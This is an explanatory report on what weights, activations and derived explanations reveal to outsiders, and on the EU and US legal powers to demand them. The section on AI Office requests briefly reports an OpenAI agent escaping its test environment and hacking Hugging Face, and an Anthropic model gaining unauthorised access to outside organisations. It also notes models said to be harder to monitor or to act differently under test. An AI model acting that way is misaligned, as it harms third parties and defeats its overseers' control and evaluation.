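# What disclosing a model's internal state gives outsiders

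## Weights, activations, explanations and the people who receive them

A machine-learning model is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a loan application or a line of text, into an output, such as a score or the next word. Most developers let outsiders see the input and output but not the calculation between them, which regulators, courts and auditors increasingly want to see too. Weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training fixes, and activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input. Weights and activations, with the gradients that anyone holding them can compute, are the model's internals. A developer can instead offer a derived explanation, which is a statement that someone computes from the model to answer a question about it. Which of these is useful depends on who receives it and what they want to know.

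### One input through a small network

Take an invented lender whose model has three inputs: income (x₁) and debts (x₂), both in tens of thousands of euros, and years in the current job (x₃). Apart from its invented numbers, the network has the shape of one in *microgpt* (2026), a university lab guide to a 200-line language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy:

h₁ = ReLU(0.5·x₁ − 0.4·x₂ + 0.2)

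h₂ = ReLU(0.3·x₃ − 0.2)

score = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 0.1)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For an applicant who earns €40,000, owes €30,000 and has been in the job for two years, h₁ is 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, h₂ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the score is 1.5. The lender approves applicants who score 2 or above, so it refuses this one.

The weights are the six constants inside the brackets that multiply or are added to the inputs and hidden values (0.5, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1). They stay the same for every applicant. The values 1.0 and 0.4 are activations produced by this application, and the next application will produce others.

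A gradient is the rate at which one number in the calculation changes when another changes slightly. Near this applicant's input values, the score rises by 0.5 for each extra €10,000 of income. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. If the correct score here, based on the lender's past records, were 2.5, the squared error would be (1.5 − 2.5)² = 1, and its gradient with respect to the weight on income would be 2 × (1.5 − 2.5) × 4 = −8. A negative gradient means that a slightly larger weight would reduce the error, so training increases the weight slightly. Each weight has its own gradient, which depends on the example and the measure of error.

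### The same numbers in a language model

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. *microgpt* follows the letter "b" through a toy model with four tokens and lists of two numbers. The table of tokens holds [−0.30, 0.40] for "b", and a table of positions holds [−0.10, 0.10] for the third position. Both lists are weights. Their sum, rescaled, is [−0.88, 1.10], and from here on the numbers are activations. An attention step then blends in information from each position so far, in shares of 0.30 for the marker that opens the text, 0.34 for the "a" after it and 0.36 for "b" itself. Engineers call these shares "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each input. After attention the list is [−0.74, 1.31], and a small network, much like the lender's, transforms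 it again.

A large model repeats this pair of steps through dozens of layers. A final multiplication by weights then produces the logits, a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process starts again.

The sizes in the table vary enormously. The first two rows come from the lab guide, the third from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the last from the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from 2026 whose weights anyone can download. The table counts one list of activations per layer and leaves out the intermediate values computed within each layer.

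| Model | Weights | Layers | Numbers per list | Activations per token | Logits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 4,192 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 27 |
| GPT-2 small | about 124 million | 12 | 768 | 9,216 | 50,257 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 36 | 2,880 | 103,680 | 201,088 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 666,624 | about 160,000 |

A model produces far fewer activations per token than it has weights, but the total grows with the length of the text. Kimi K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, and an input of that length would produce about 700 billion activations by this count, a quarter as many as the model has weights. A model may also use only some of its weights for each token. In each layer of gpt-oss-120b, a routing step selects 4 of 128 blocks of weights ("experts"), so each token uses only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights.

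Weights are stored in a file, but activations exist only for inputs that someone has run through the model. A request for a model's activations therefore needs to specify the inputs and the layers. A request for gradients also needs to specify a measure of error.

### Levels of access

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Black-box access lets someone only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them read, run and modify the model's internals. This includes fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples to see what the model can be brought to do. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. It is independent of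 the other two, since someone can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on, or have the training data without being able to query the model.

In practice, access often falls between black-box and white-box. Casper and colleagues call it "grey-box" when it is partial, as when an interface returns next-token probabilities or the activations of some neurons. They call it "de facto white-box" when an auditor can run any analysis on the internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They argue that auditors need more than black-box access, and later experiments have tested this claim.

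### Kinds of derived explanation

Some explanations need only queries, while others need the internals. The main kinds, with an example of each, are these:

- A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the result. "With an income of €50,000 instead of €40,000, you would have got the loan."
- A feature attribution divides a result among the parts of the input, either by altering the input and watching the output or by computing gradients. "Each €10,000 of debt took 0.4 off your score."
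- A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone fits to imitate the original. "Score = 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debts + 0.3 × years in job + 0.1."
- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. "These activations are enough to tell whether the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal."
- A concept vector is a direction among the activations that corresponds to a familiar idea. "The label 'zebra' becomes likelier as the activations move in the direction for stripes."
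- A feature description labels one of the many components into which a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has separated the activations. "This component is active on text about contracts."
- A mechanistic account traces the steps of the calculation. "h₁ sets income against debts, h₂ depends on time in the job, and the score adds the two."
- A self-explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own output. "I advised against the loan because of the debts."

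Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and an unfaithful explanation can look correct. The surrogate formula above gives the refused applicant the right score, 1.5, but it fails for someone who earns €20,000, owes €40,000 and has eight years in the job. The formula gives this person 1.9, a refusal, while the network gives 2.3, an approval. The scores differ because the sum inside h₁ is −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero, while the formula keeps subtracting. Self-explanations are even less reliable. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to be faithful to the process behind them.

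### Who receives the material

A person affected by a decision, such as the refused applicant, has questions about one case. They want to know why it was decided that way, whether they have grounds to contest the decision, and what to change before trying again.

An auditor or regulator asks whether the system as a whole discriminates, has dangerous capabilities, or breaks a rule on inputs that nobody has tried yet. Querying the system can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to test.

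A rightsholder, such as a novelist or a newspaper, wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular work and whether the model can reproduce it. Much of that answer may be in the training data rather than in the model itself.

A competitor wants to build an equally good model for less money. One way is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another from its outputs or internals. Developers rarely intend to inform competitors, but a competitor may be the opposing party in a lawsuit or may download what a developer has published. The law gives these four kinds of recipient very different powers to demand material.

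### When a disclosure is informative

A disclosure is informative if it helps the recipient answer their question better than queries alone would, given their computing power and skill. A patient person who could submit any application to the lender's network and see the exact score would soon work out how the score depends on each input, so a list of the weights would add nothing. The refused applicant, who applied only once and saw no score, would learn a good deal from the same list, provided someone explained how to use it.

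Classical information theory leaves the recipient's abilities out. The Shannon information that X carries about Y, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone with unlimited computing power. The data-processing inequality then states that no calculation t can add to it:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

An explanation computed from a model's internals contains at most as much Shannon information as the internals themselves. If the explanation also draws on other data, such as an applicant's file for a counterfactual or labelled examples for a probe, that data must be counted along with the internals for this limit to hold. On this measure alone, handing over the weights would always be at least as good as explaining them.

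Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the recipient back in. Let Y be the answer to the recipient's question and X the material they receive. Let V, the "predictive family", be the set of methods they are able to use. Each method f in V takes some material x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to each possible answer y. The usable information in X about Y is

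I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The term −log f[x](y) is a penalty that is zero if the method gave the true answer a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. E is the average over cases, and "inf" means the lowest average penalty that any method in V can reach. H_V(Y|X) is thus the uncertainty left after the recipient has done their best with X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a recipient who gets no material. If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, H_V(Y) is 1 bit with logarithms to base 2. If the best available method uses X to reach the right answer nine times in ten, and states 90 percent confidence each time, H_V(Y|X) is about 0.47 bits and the usable information is about 0.53 bits. When V contains every possible method, I_V becomes ordinary Shannon information.

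Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. Suppose an army intercepts a long encrypted order, X, and knows the public RSA key used to encrypt it. Y is whether the order is to attack. With unlimited computing power the army could break the key, so the ciphertext carries as much Shannon information about Y as the original text. No real army has a method for that in its V, so I_V(X→Y) is close to zero. A recipient who also has the private key can work out Y, but only if their V includes running the decryption program. A recipient who can only read needs the decrypted text t(X), and for them I_V(t(X)→Y) is far greater than I_V(X→Y).

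A refused applicant who receives the model's weights is like someone who has an encrypted message and its key but no program to decrypt it. A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant the one thing they need to know, which is what change to their application would have altered the decision. Unlike decryption, which restores the whole message, an explanation leaves out nearly everything in the weights. The omission matters little to the applicant but a great deal to a competitor.

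Researchers disagree somewhat about how to describe the gain. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information and never applied to usable information.

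Queries enter through an extension by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*. Write Q for what the recipient can learn from the queries they can afford, and D for the disclosed material. The disclosure is informative when

I_V(D→Y|Q) = H_V(Y|Q) − H_V(Y|Q, D)

is greater than zero. Q appears in both terms because D has to supply only what Q lacks. Scoring D and Q separately and subtracting would penalise D for omitting things the recipient already knows. In one layer of ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech by subtraction, and 0.20 bits once the probe also had the baseline, here the plain word representations.

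Leaving out the baseline can also make a disclosure look better than it is. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked four influential studies that had used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. Garg compared each probe with a baseline, the accuracy possible from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. In those cases, an auditor who already had the text would have gained little from the activations.

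Computing power limits V. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at 4.25 bits each, so the file is 60.8 GiB and the model can run on a single 80 GB graphics processor. At the same precision, Kimi K3's weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes. Someone with that file and only a laptop would have all the Shannon information in the weights but no practical way to run the model.

Skill is a less stable limit, because recipients can now use AI models to supply it. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes research in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra interpreted and modified a model's raw weights, written out as text. He also reports that a much smaller model on a laptop could interpret such weights. Each new tool of this kind enlarges V, which can lower H_V(Y|X) but never raise it, so a file that was useless to a recipient last year may be informative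 today.

The formula can overstate how much disclosure helps people. I_V can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every V to include the option of ignoring X, and because "inf" assumes that the recipient finds the best method available. People don't reliably ignore unhelpful information or find the best method. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value in a single case can be negative, when a predictor would have done better without the input. The applicant with eight years in the job would be such a case. With the surrogate formula, they would expect a refusal and might never apply, although the lender's network would have approved the loan.

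## What the law lets outsiders demand

Most legal powers to look inside an AI model belong to regulators, and few of the laws granting them mention weights or activations. They usually refer to documents, data or source code, which leaves open whether a file of weights counts as any of these. The table lists the main powers and the material that each legal text names. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

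| Who can demand it | Legal basis | What the text names |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, for general-purpose models | EU AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | Query access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, "system state" |
| National authorities, for high-risk AI systems | EU AI Act, Article 74 | Documentation and data sets; source code under two conditions |
| AI Office, for certain AI systems | EU AI Act, Article 75a | The same, plus access to the system and explanations of it |
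| Data protection authorities | GDPR, Article 58 | Personal data, any information they need, premises and equipment |
| European Commission, for very large platforms | Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | Access to algorithms, databases and IT systems, and explanations of them |
| Users of connected products | EU Data Act | Raw and pre-processed data from the product |
| Independent auditors in Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, from 2028 |
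| Parties to a lawsuit | Rules of court procedure | Whatever the judge orders |

A person affected by a decision can demand an explanation of it, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that providing only a formula is not enough. Rightsholders and competitors have no inspection powers. They depend on what developers must publish and on what a court orders disclosed in a lawsuit.

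### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can ask the company that develops a model for documents and information, and under Article 92 it can also evaluate the model itself.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes. The office may check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it first consults the AI Board, which represents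 the member states. A request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines under these rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Article 92 refers to access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface for sending queries to a model, and on its own it usually gives black-box access. The article does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work and entered into force on 10 August 2026, is much more specific. Its Article 2(2) lists what the Commission may request:

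- access through APIs
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"

The regulation does not define "system state" either, but activations fit the ordinary meaning, since they are numbers the system holds while it produces a reply. The phrase could also cover a hidden prompt or notes the system has stored from earlier in the conversation. The word "modify" matters because an evaluator who can change an activation and watch the output can test what that activation does.

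With access to the provider's infrastructure, the Commission can run a very large model without hardware of its own. Its decision can also set minimum standards of speed and capacity, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for more. It therefore does not need to know in advance which tools the company has. These might include versions of a model without the public product's safety filters, or in-house programs for reading activations.

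The list leaves out training data, which the AI Office would have to seek through its separate power to request documents and information. The Commission must specify the components it wants, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission could hardly justify requesting the weights to test how a chatbot answers dangerous questions, but it would have a better reason if it suspected that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

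Two points could lead to disputes. The regulation provides for "access to" weights but does not settle whether the Commission may take a copy. A provider might instead offer to let officials run their analyses on its servers, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. A provider could also refuse access altogether, arguing that an implementing regulation cannot add weights to an article that names only source code. The Commission could reply that "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include them.

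### Experts, logs and business secrets

The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under its regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether the expert had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has done evaluation work for the Commission before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned by working with the developers.

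The Commission can find experts through a public call, a standing list, a procurement procedure or the Act's scientific panel. All experts must declare their interests. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model. Test questions lose much of their value once the developer knows them, since it can train the model to pass. Logs of a white-box evaluation would reveal even more, such as which layers the evaluators examined and what they suspected. But companies also use logs to notice when somebody is copying their weights, so the regulation allows logging to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality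 of the evaluation require. The Commission must also check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

When the Commission moves towards fining a provider, that provider may see the Commission's file, which can include documents from its rivals. The provider receives the documents that the Commission's preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider may read the rest of the file without redactions. If one of them takes a job with the provider or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents.

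The Commission can require these outside advisers to read the documents on its own premises, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them. If a company that supplied material fails to identify its business secrets when the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has begun by asking model providers for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk.

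Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents of the requests to the news site Euractiv but did not name the companies. According to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A provider that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

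The Commission sent a separate set of questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and Euractiv reported that many had published little or nothing. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book benefits from this only indirectly, because the summary need not list every work.

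Other requests concerned a series of security incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report about two of them. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

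In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Written answers can only partly settle this last point, because they rely on tests that the companies designed and ran themselves. With access to the running model, the Commission could check those answers.

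None of these accounts mentions a request for weights, source code or a running model. But on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission can also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations. They argued that the strictest duties in the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations.

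### Source code and data for high-risk systems

Separate rules in the AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of these rules. *Article 74* of the Act, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out what these authorities can obtain. They get full access to the documentation and to the data sets for training, validating and testing the system, as far as their work requires. They get the source code only if it is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and checks based on the data and documentation have failed to settle the question.

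The article does not mention weights. In the invented lender's network, the source code would be the three formulas with the constants left blank, and the weights would be the constants. Regulation 2026/1755 lists source code and weights separately, which suggests that the Commission regards them as different. If so, an authority could receive the lender's code and all its past loan records but not the weights. It could use the code and records to train a copy, but training often involves random choices, so the copy might decide some applications differently from the original.

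An older law may fill the gap. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance (2019/1020), which applies alongside Article 74, gives authorities access to a product's "embedded software" when they need it to assess compliance. They can also take samples and reverse-engineer them. Weights stored in a medical device could well count as embedded software, since the device cannot work without them, but the regulation does not mention weights.

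Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities can make little use yet of the power it gives them to request source code. They may request code only to check whether high-risk systems meet the requirements for such systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, shows that the EU has postponed those requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

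The requirements apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private lender that starts using a model in 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to show its code under this article.

The same amending law gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority and some further ones under Article 75a. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order a company to provide "access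 to, and explanations relating to" its AI systems, and the two conditions that protect source code do not apply to this power. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation risks penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, have weaker powers. They can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain the information and documentation that exist under the Act, but the amended Article 77 does not give them access to the model.

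### Platforms

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission its own powers over very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. During an inspection under Article 69, officials can require a platform to give them access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain how they work. Under Article 72, the Commission can order similar access and explanations during routine monitoring, including for databases. Neither article mentions weights, but the models that rank posts or select advertisements are algorithms in the ordinary sense, and they cannot work without their weights.

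These provisions and Article 75a of the AI Act are unusual in letting an authority demand an explanation as well as access. Officials who could not interpret a file of weights may learn a good deal from an engineer who has to answer their questions on the record. However, the company chooses how to explain its system, and officials who receive only the explanation cannot test whether it is faithful. If they also have access to the system, they can test cases where the explanation might not match what the model does.

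### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data. Article 58 lets them obtain all personal data that a company processes and "all information" they need for their tasks, carry out audits, and enter premises to examine equipment. This wording is broad enough to include weights, activations and training data if an authority needs them for an investigation. Lawyers disagree about when a model's weights contain personal data, but the question matters less here because an authority can also demand non-personal information it needs. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, which is more than the AI Act allows for refusing the AI Office.

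These authorities may hold both sets of powers for some public uses. The AI Act requires member states to choose either the data protection authority or a body designated under the same conditions to supervise high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections. A data protection authority chosen for this role can use Article 74 to obtain training data and, eventually, source code.

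### Users of connected products

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives rights to users as well as regulators. It covers connected products, such as cars, thermostats and tractors, that collect and can transmit data about their use or surroundings. Users can demand the data their product generates and have it sent to another company, such as an independent repair shop.

Under Recital 15, the Act covers raw data and data that the manufacturer has pre-processed to make them understandable and usable. It does not cover information "inferred or derived" from those data, particularly when the information results from further investment in complex proprietary algorithms. For example, if a smart thermostat records a voltage from its sensor, converts it to a temperature and predicts that the occupants will be home at six, the voltage is raw, the temperature is pre-processed,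 and the prediction is inferred.

Nobody has settled whether the Act covers a model's internals. In most products, it probably doesn't cover the weights, because the manufacturer fixes them before the sale and the user's activity does not generate them. A thermostat that keeps learning in the user's home is a harder case. Its new weights result from the user's behaviour, but they also look like something a complex algorithm has derived from that behaviour.

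Activations are even harder to classify, because every one results from the product's use. A network's first layer may do little more than remove noise from a signal, which resembles pre-processing. Later layers combine signals into features such as "someone is in the room", which resembles inference. There is no agreed point in a network where pre-processing becomes inference. The recital's test favours the manufacturer, since pre-processing is supposed to make data easier to understand, and activations are harder to understand than the readings they come from.

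In practice the question may rarely arise. The Act covers data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable and can obtain without disproportionate effort, and most products overwrite their activations almost at once. A manufacturer that stores activations to improve its models would have a weaker defence, because it could not argue that nobody can retrieve them. The Act also forbids users who obtain activations from using them to develop a competing connected product.

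### State and federal law in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. Illinois acted last, and its core requirements are substantially the same as those of the other two states, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so they also cover developers based elsewhere.

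These laws mainly produce documents. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in 2026 as Public Act 104-0538. The engrossed text of the bill applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions.

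The Illinois act is one of the few laws that define a model weight, and its definition is close to the usual technical ones. It uses the term mainly to protect weights rather than to let outsiders see them. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 1 January 2028 a large developer's framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer.

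This duty is narrower than a general obligation to prevent theft, because the developer writes the security rules it must follow. The duty to report theft is also narrow. In the engrossed text, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer must report such incidents within 72 hours, but a competitor could copy the weights without triggering that rule.

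Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits, which begin in 2028. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer pays the auditor's fee, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

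Whether "all materials" would include the weights depends on what the auditor has to establish. The audit tests whether the company complies with the act, not whether the model is safe. An auditor can check the security of the weights by reviewing who can open the files and what the access records show, without opening the files. An auditor who doubted the company's account of its risk assessments would have a stronger claim to examine the model. The public receives a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

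The federal government has relied on cooperation so far. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model within it. Some members of Congress want binding rules. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) on proposals that include placing government evaluators inside AI companies. None of them had become law by early December. Evaluators working inside a company could in principle see far more than those who receive documents, but a bill would still have to specify which systems they may open.

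### Rules and rulings across ten settings

The widest comparison of disclosure rules is *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which covers 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, in ten settings that include insurance, hiring, credit, policing and the courts. The researchers used a language model to search for the rules, then read and classified them by hand. Every setting required some documentation, and few routinely required more. In most settings, a regulator or court could ask to test the model with chosen inputs, or order the company to hand over training data or source code.

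The total of 54 counts some laws several times. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, the GDPR and a British data law each appear under five settings, so these three account for 15 entries. Seven entries guarantee outsiders nothing, because they leave the review to the organisation that uses the model. They include three federal policies on the US government's own AI, and the American and British supervisory guidance on bank models.

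Only three of the listed rules automatically guarantee more than documentation. California requires disclosure of the model or its formula for car insurance rating plans and for the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Idaho requires disclosure of both the model and its training data for similar tools. Such tools are often short scoring formulas, and anyone who receives such a formula also receives its weights. A rule that works well for a ten-line formula would have a very different effect on a network with billions of weights.

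Chou and colleagues record that parties obtained source code in five of the 11 cases, all five about software that analyses DNA evidence in criminal trials. In another DNA case, the party got only black-box testing. The other five cases, including *State v. Loomis*, produced only documentation. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of a commercial risk score in sentencing. US rules of procedure may go further and let an opposing party obtain the code and data needed to repeat the training.

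The survey's categories are less precise than the laws. It lists "the model and its training data" as available on request under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but Article 74 names data and source code, not the model. The survey also has no separate category for weights or activations. This hardly matters for a short formula or a DNA program, because the code contains most of what determines the result. A neural network's code contains very little of what determines its result, so a court order to disclose "the source code" may leave out the part the other side most needs.

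## What can be learned from the weights alone

Someone who obtains a model's weights has a file of numbers arranged in tables and can use it in three ways. They can read the numbers directly, much as a person or a language model reads text. They can do calculations on the numbers, for instance to measure how strongly each input connects to the next layer. They can also run the model on inputs they choose, which gives them private black-box access with no usage limits and no log the developer can inspect.

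These uses require different kinds of access. Someone who only wants to run the model could do so through an interface, without having the file. In November 2026, a report that language models can read other networks' weights directly led several researchers to test which of the three uses accounts for the reported result.

### Different numbers, same function

Imagine that the lender's network used tanh instead of ReLU and weighted its two hidden values differently. Tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, and reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output: tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Call this network A:

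h₁ = tanh(0.5·x₁ − 0.4·x₂ + 0.2)

h₂ = tanh(0.3·x₃ − 0.2)

score = 2·h₁ + h₂

For the refused applicant, the sums in the brackets are 1.0 and 0.4 as before, so h₁ is tanh(1.0) = 0.76 and h₂ is tanh(0.4) = 0.38. The score is 1.52 + 0.38 = 1.90. Now take network B:

h₁ = tanh(0.3·x₃ − 0.2)

h₂ = tanh(−0.5·x₁ + 0.4·x₂ − 0.2)

score = h₁ − 2·h₂

Here h₁ is 0.38 and h₂ is tanh(−1.0) = −0.76, so the score is 0.38 + 1.52 = 1.90 again. Network B has the two units in the opposite order, and every weight into and out of the unit for income and debts has the opposite sign. The reversals cancel out, so the two networks agree on every applicant. Their weights, with zeros for the missing connections, look quite different:

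| | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5, −0.4, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.3, −0.2 | 2, 1 |
| Network B | 0, 0, 0.3, −0.2 | −0.5, 0.4, 0, −0.2 | 1, −2 |

Two units can be ordered in two ways and each can have either sign, which gives 2 × 2² = 8 arrangements of the same network. A layer of n tanh units has n!·2ⁿ arrangements, where n! is the number of possible orders. For eight units, that is 40,320 × 256 = 10,321,920. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that a tanh network with one hidden layer has no other equivalents of the same size if it has no redundant units.

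Other network designs have more equivalent lists of weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains that in a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights leaving a unit by any positive number and divide those entering it by the same number without changing what the network computes, so there are infinitely many equivalent lists. Some parts of transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow rotations or any other reversible linear transformation, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

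Because of these symmetries, a position in the middle of the file has no fixed meaning. An auditor who learned that the fortieth unit of one model responds to debts could not infer anything about the fortieth unit of another model with the same design. But the inputs and outputs keep their order. In both networks above, the first weight of each unit applies to income, which makes the first layer easier to interpret than later layers.

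Mathematical results also limit how much a file of weights can reveal beyond what queries do. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) discusses Charles Fefferman's proof about tanh networks with several layers. Under certain conditions on the weights, the network's function determines its architecture and all its weights, apart from the order and signs of the units. Someone who knew the exact output for every possible input could therefore work out the weights in principle. Real recipients have only a limited number of rounded outputs, so the practical question is how much work the file saves them.

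### Reading, computing and running

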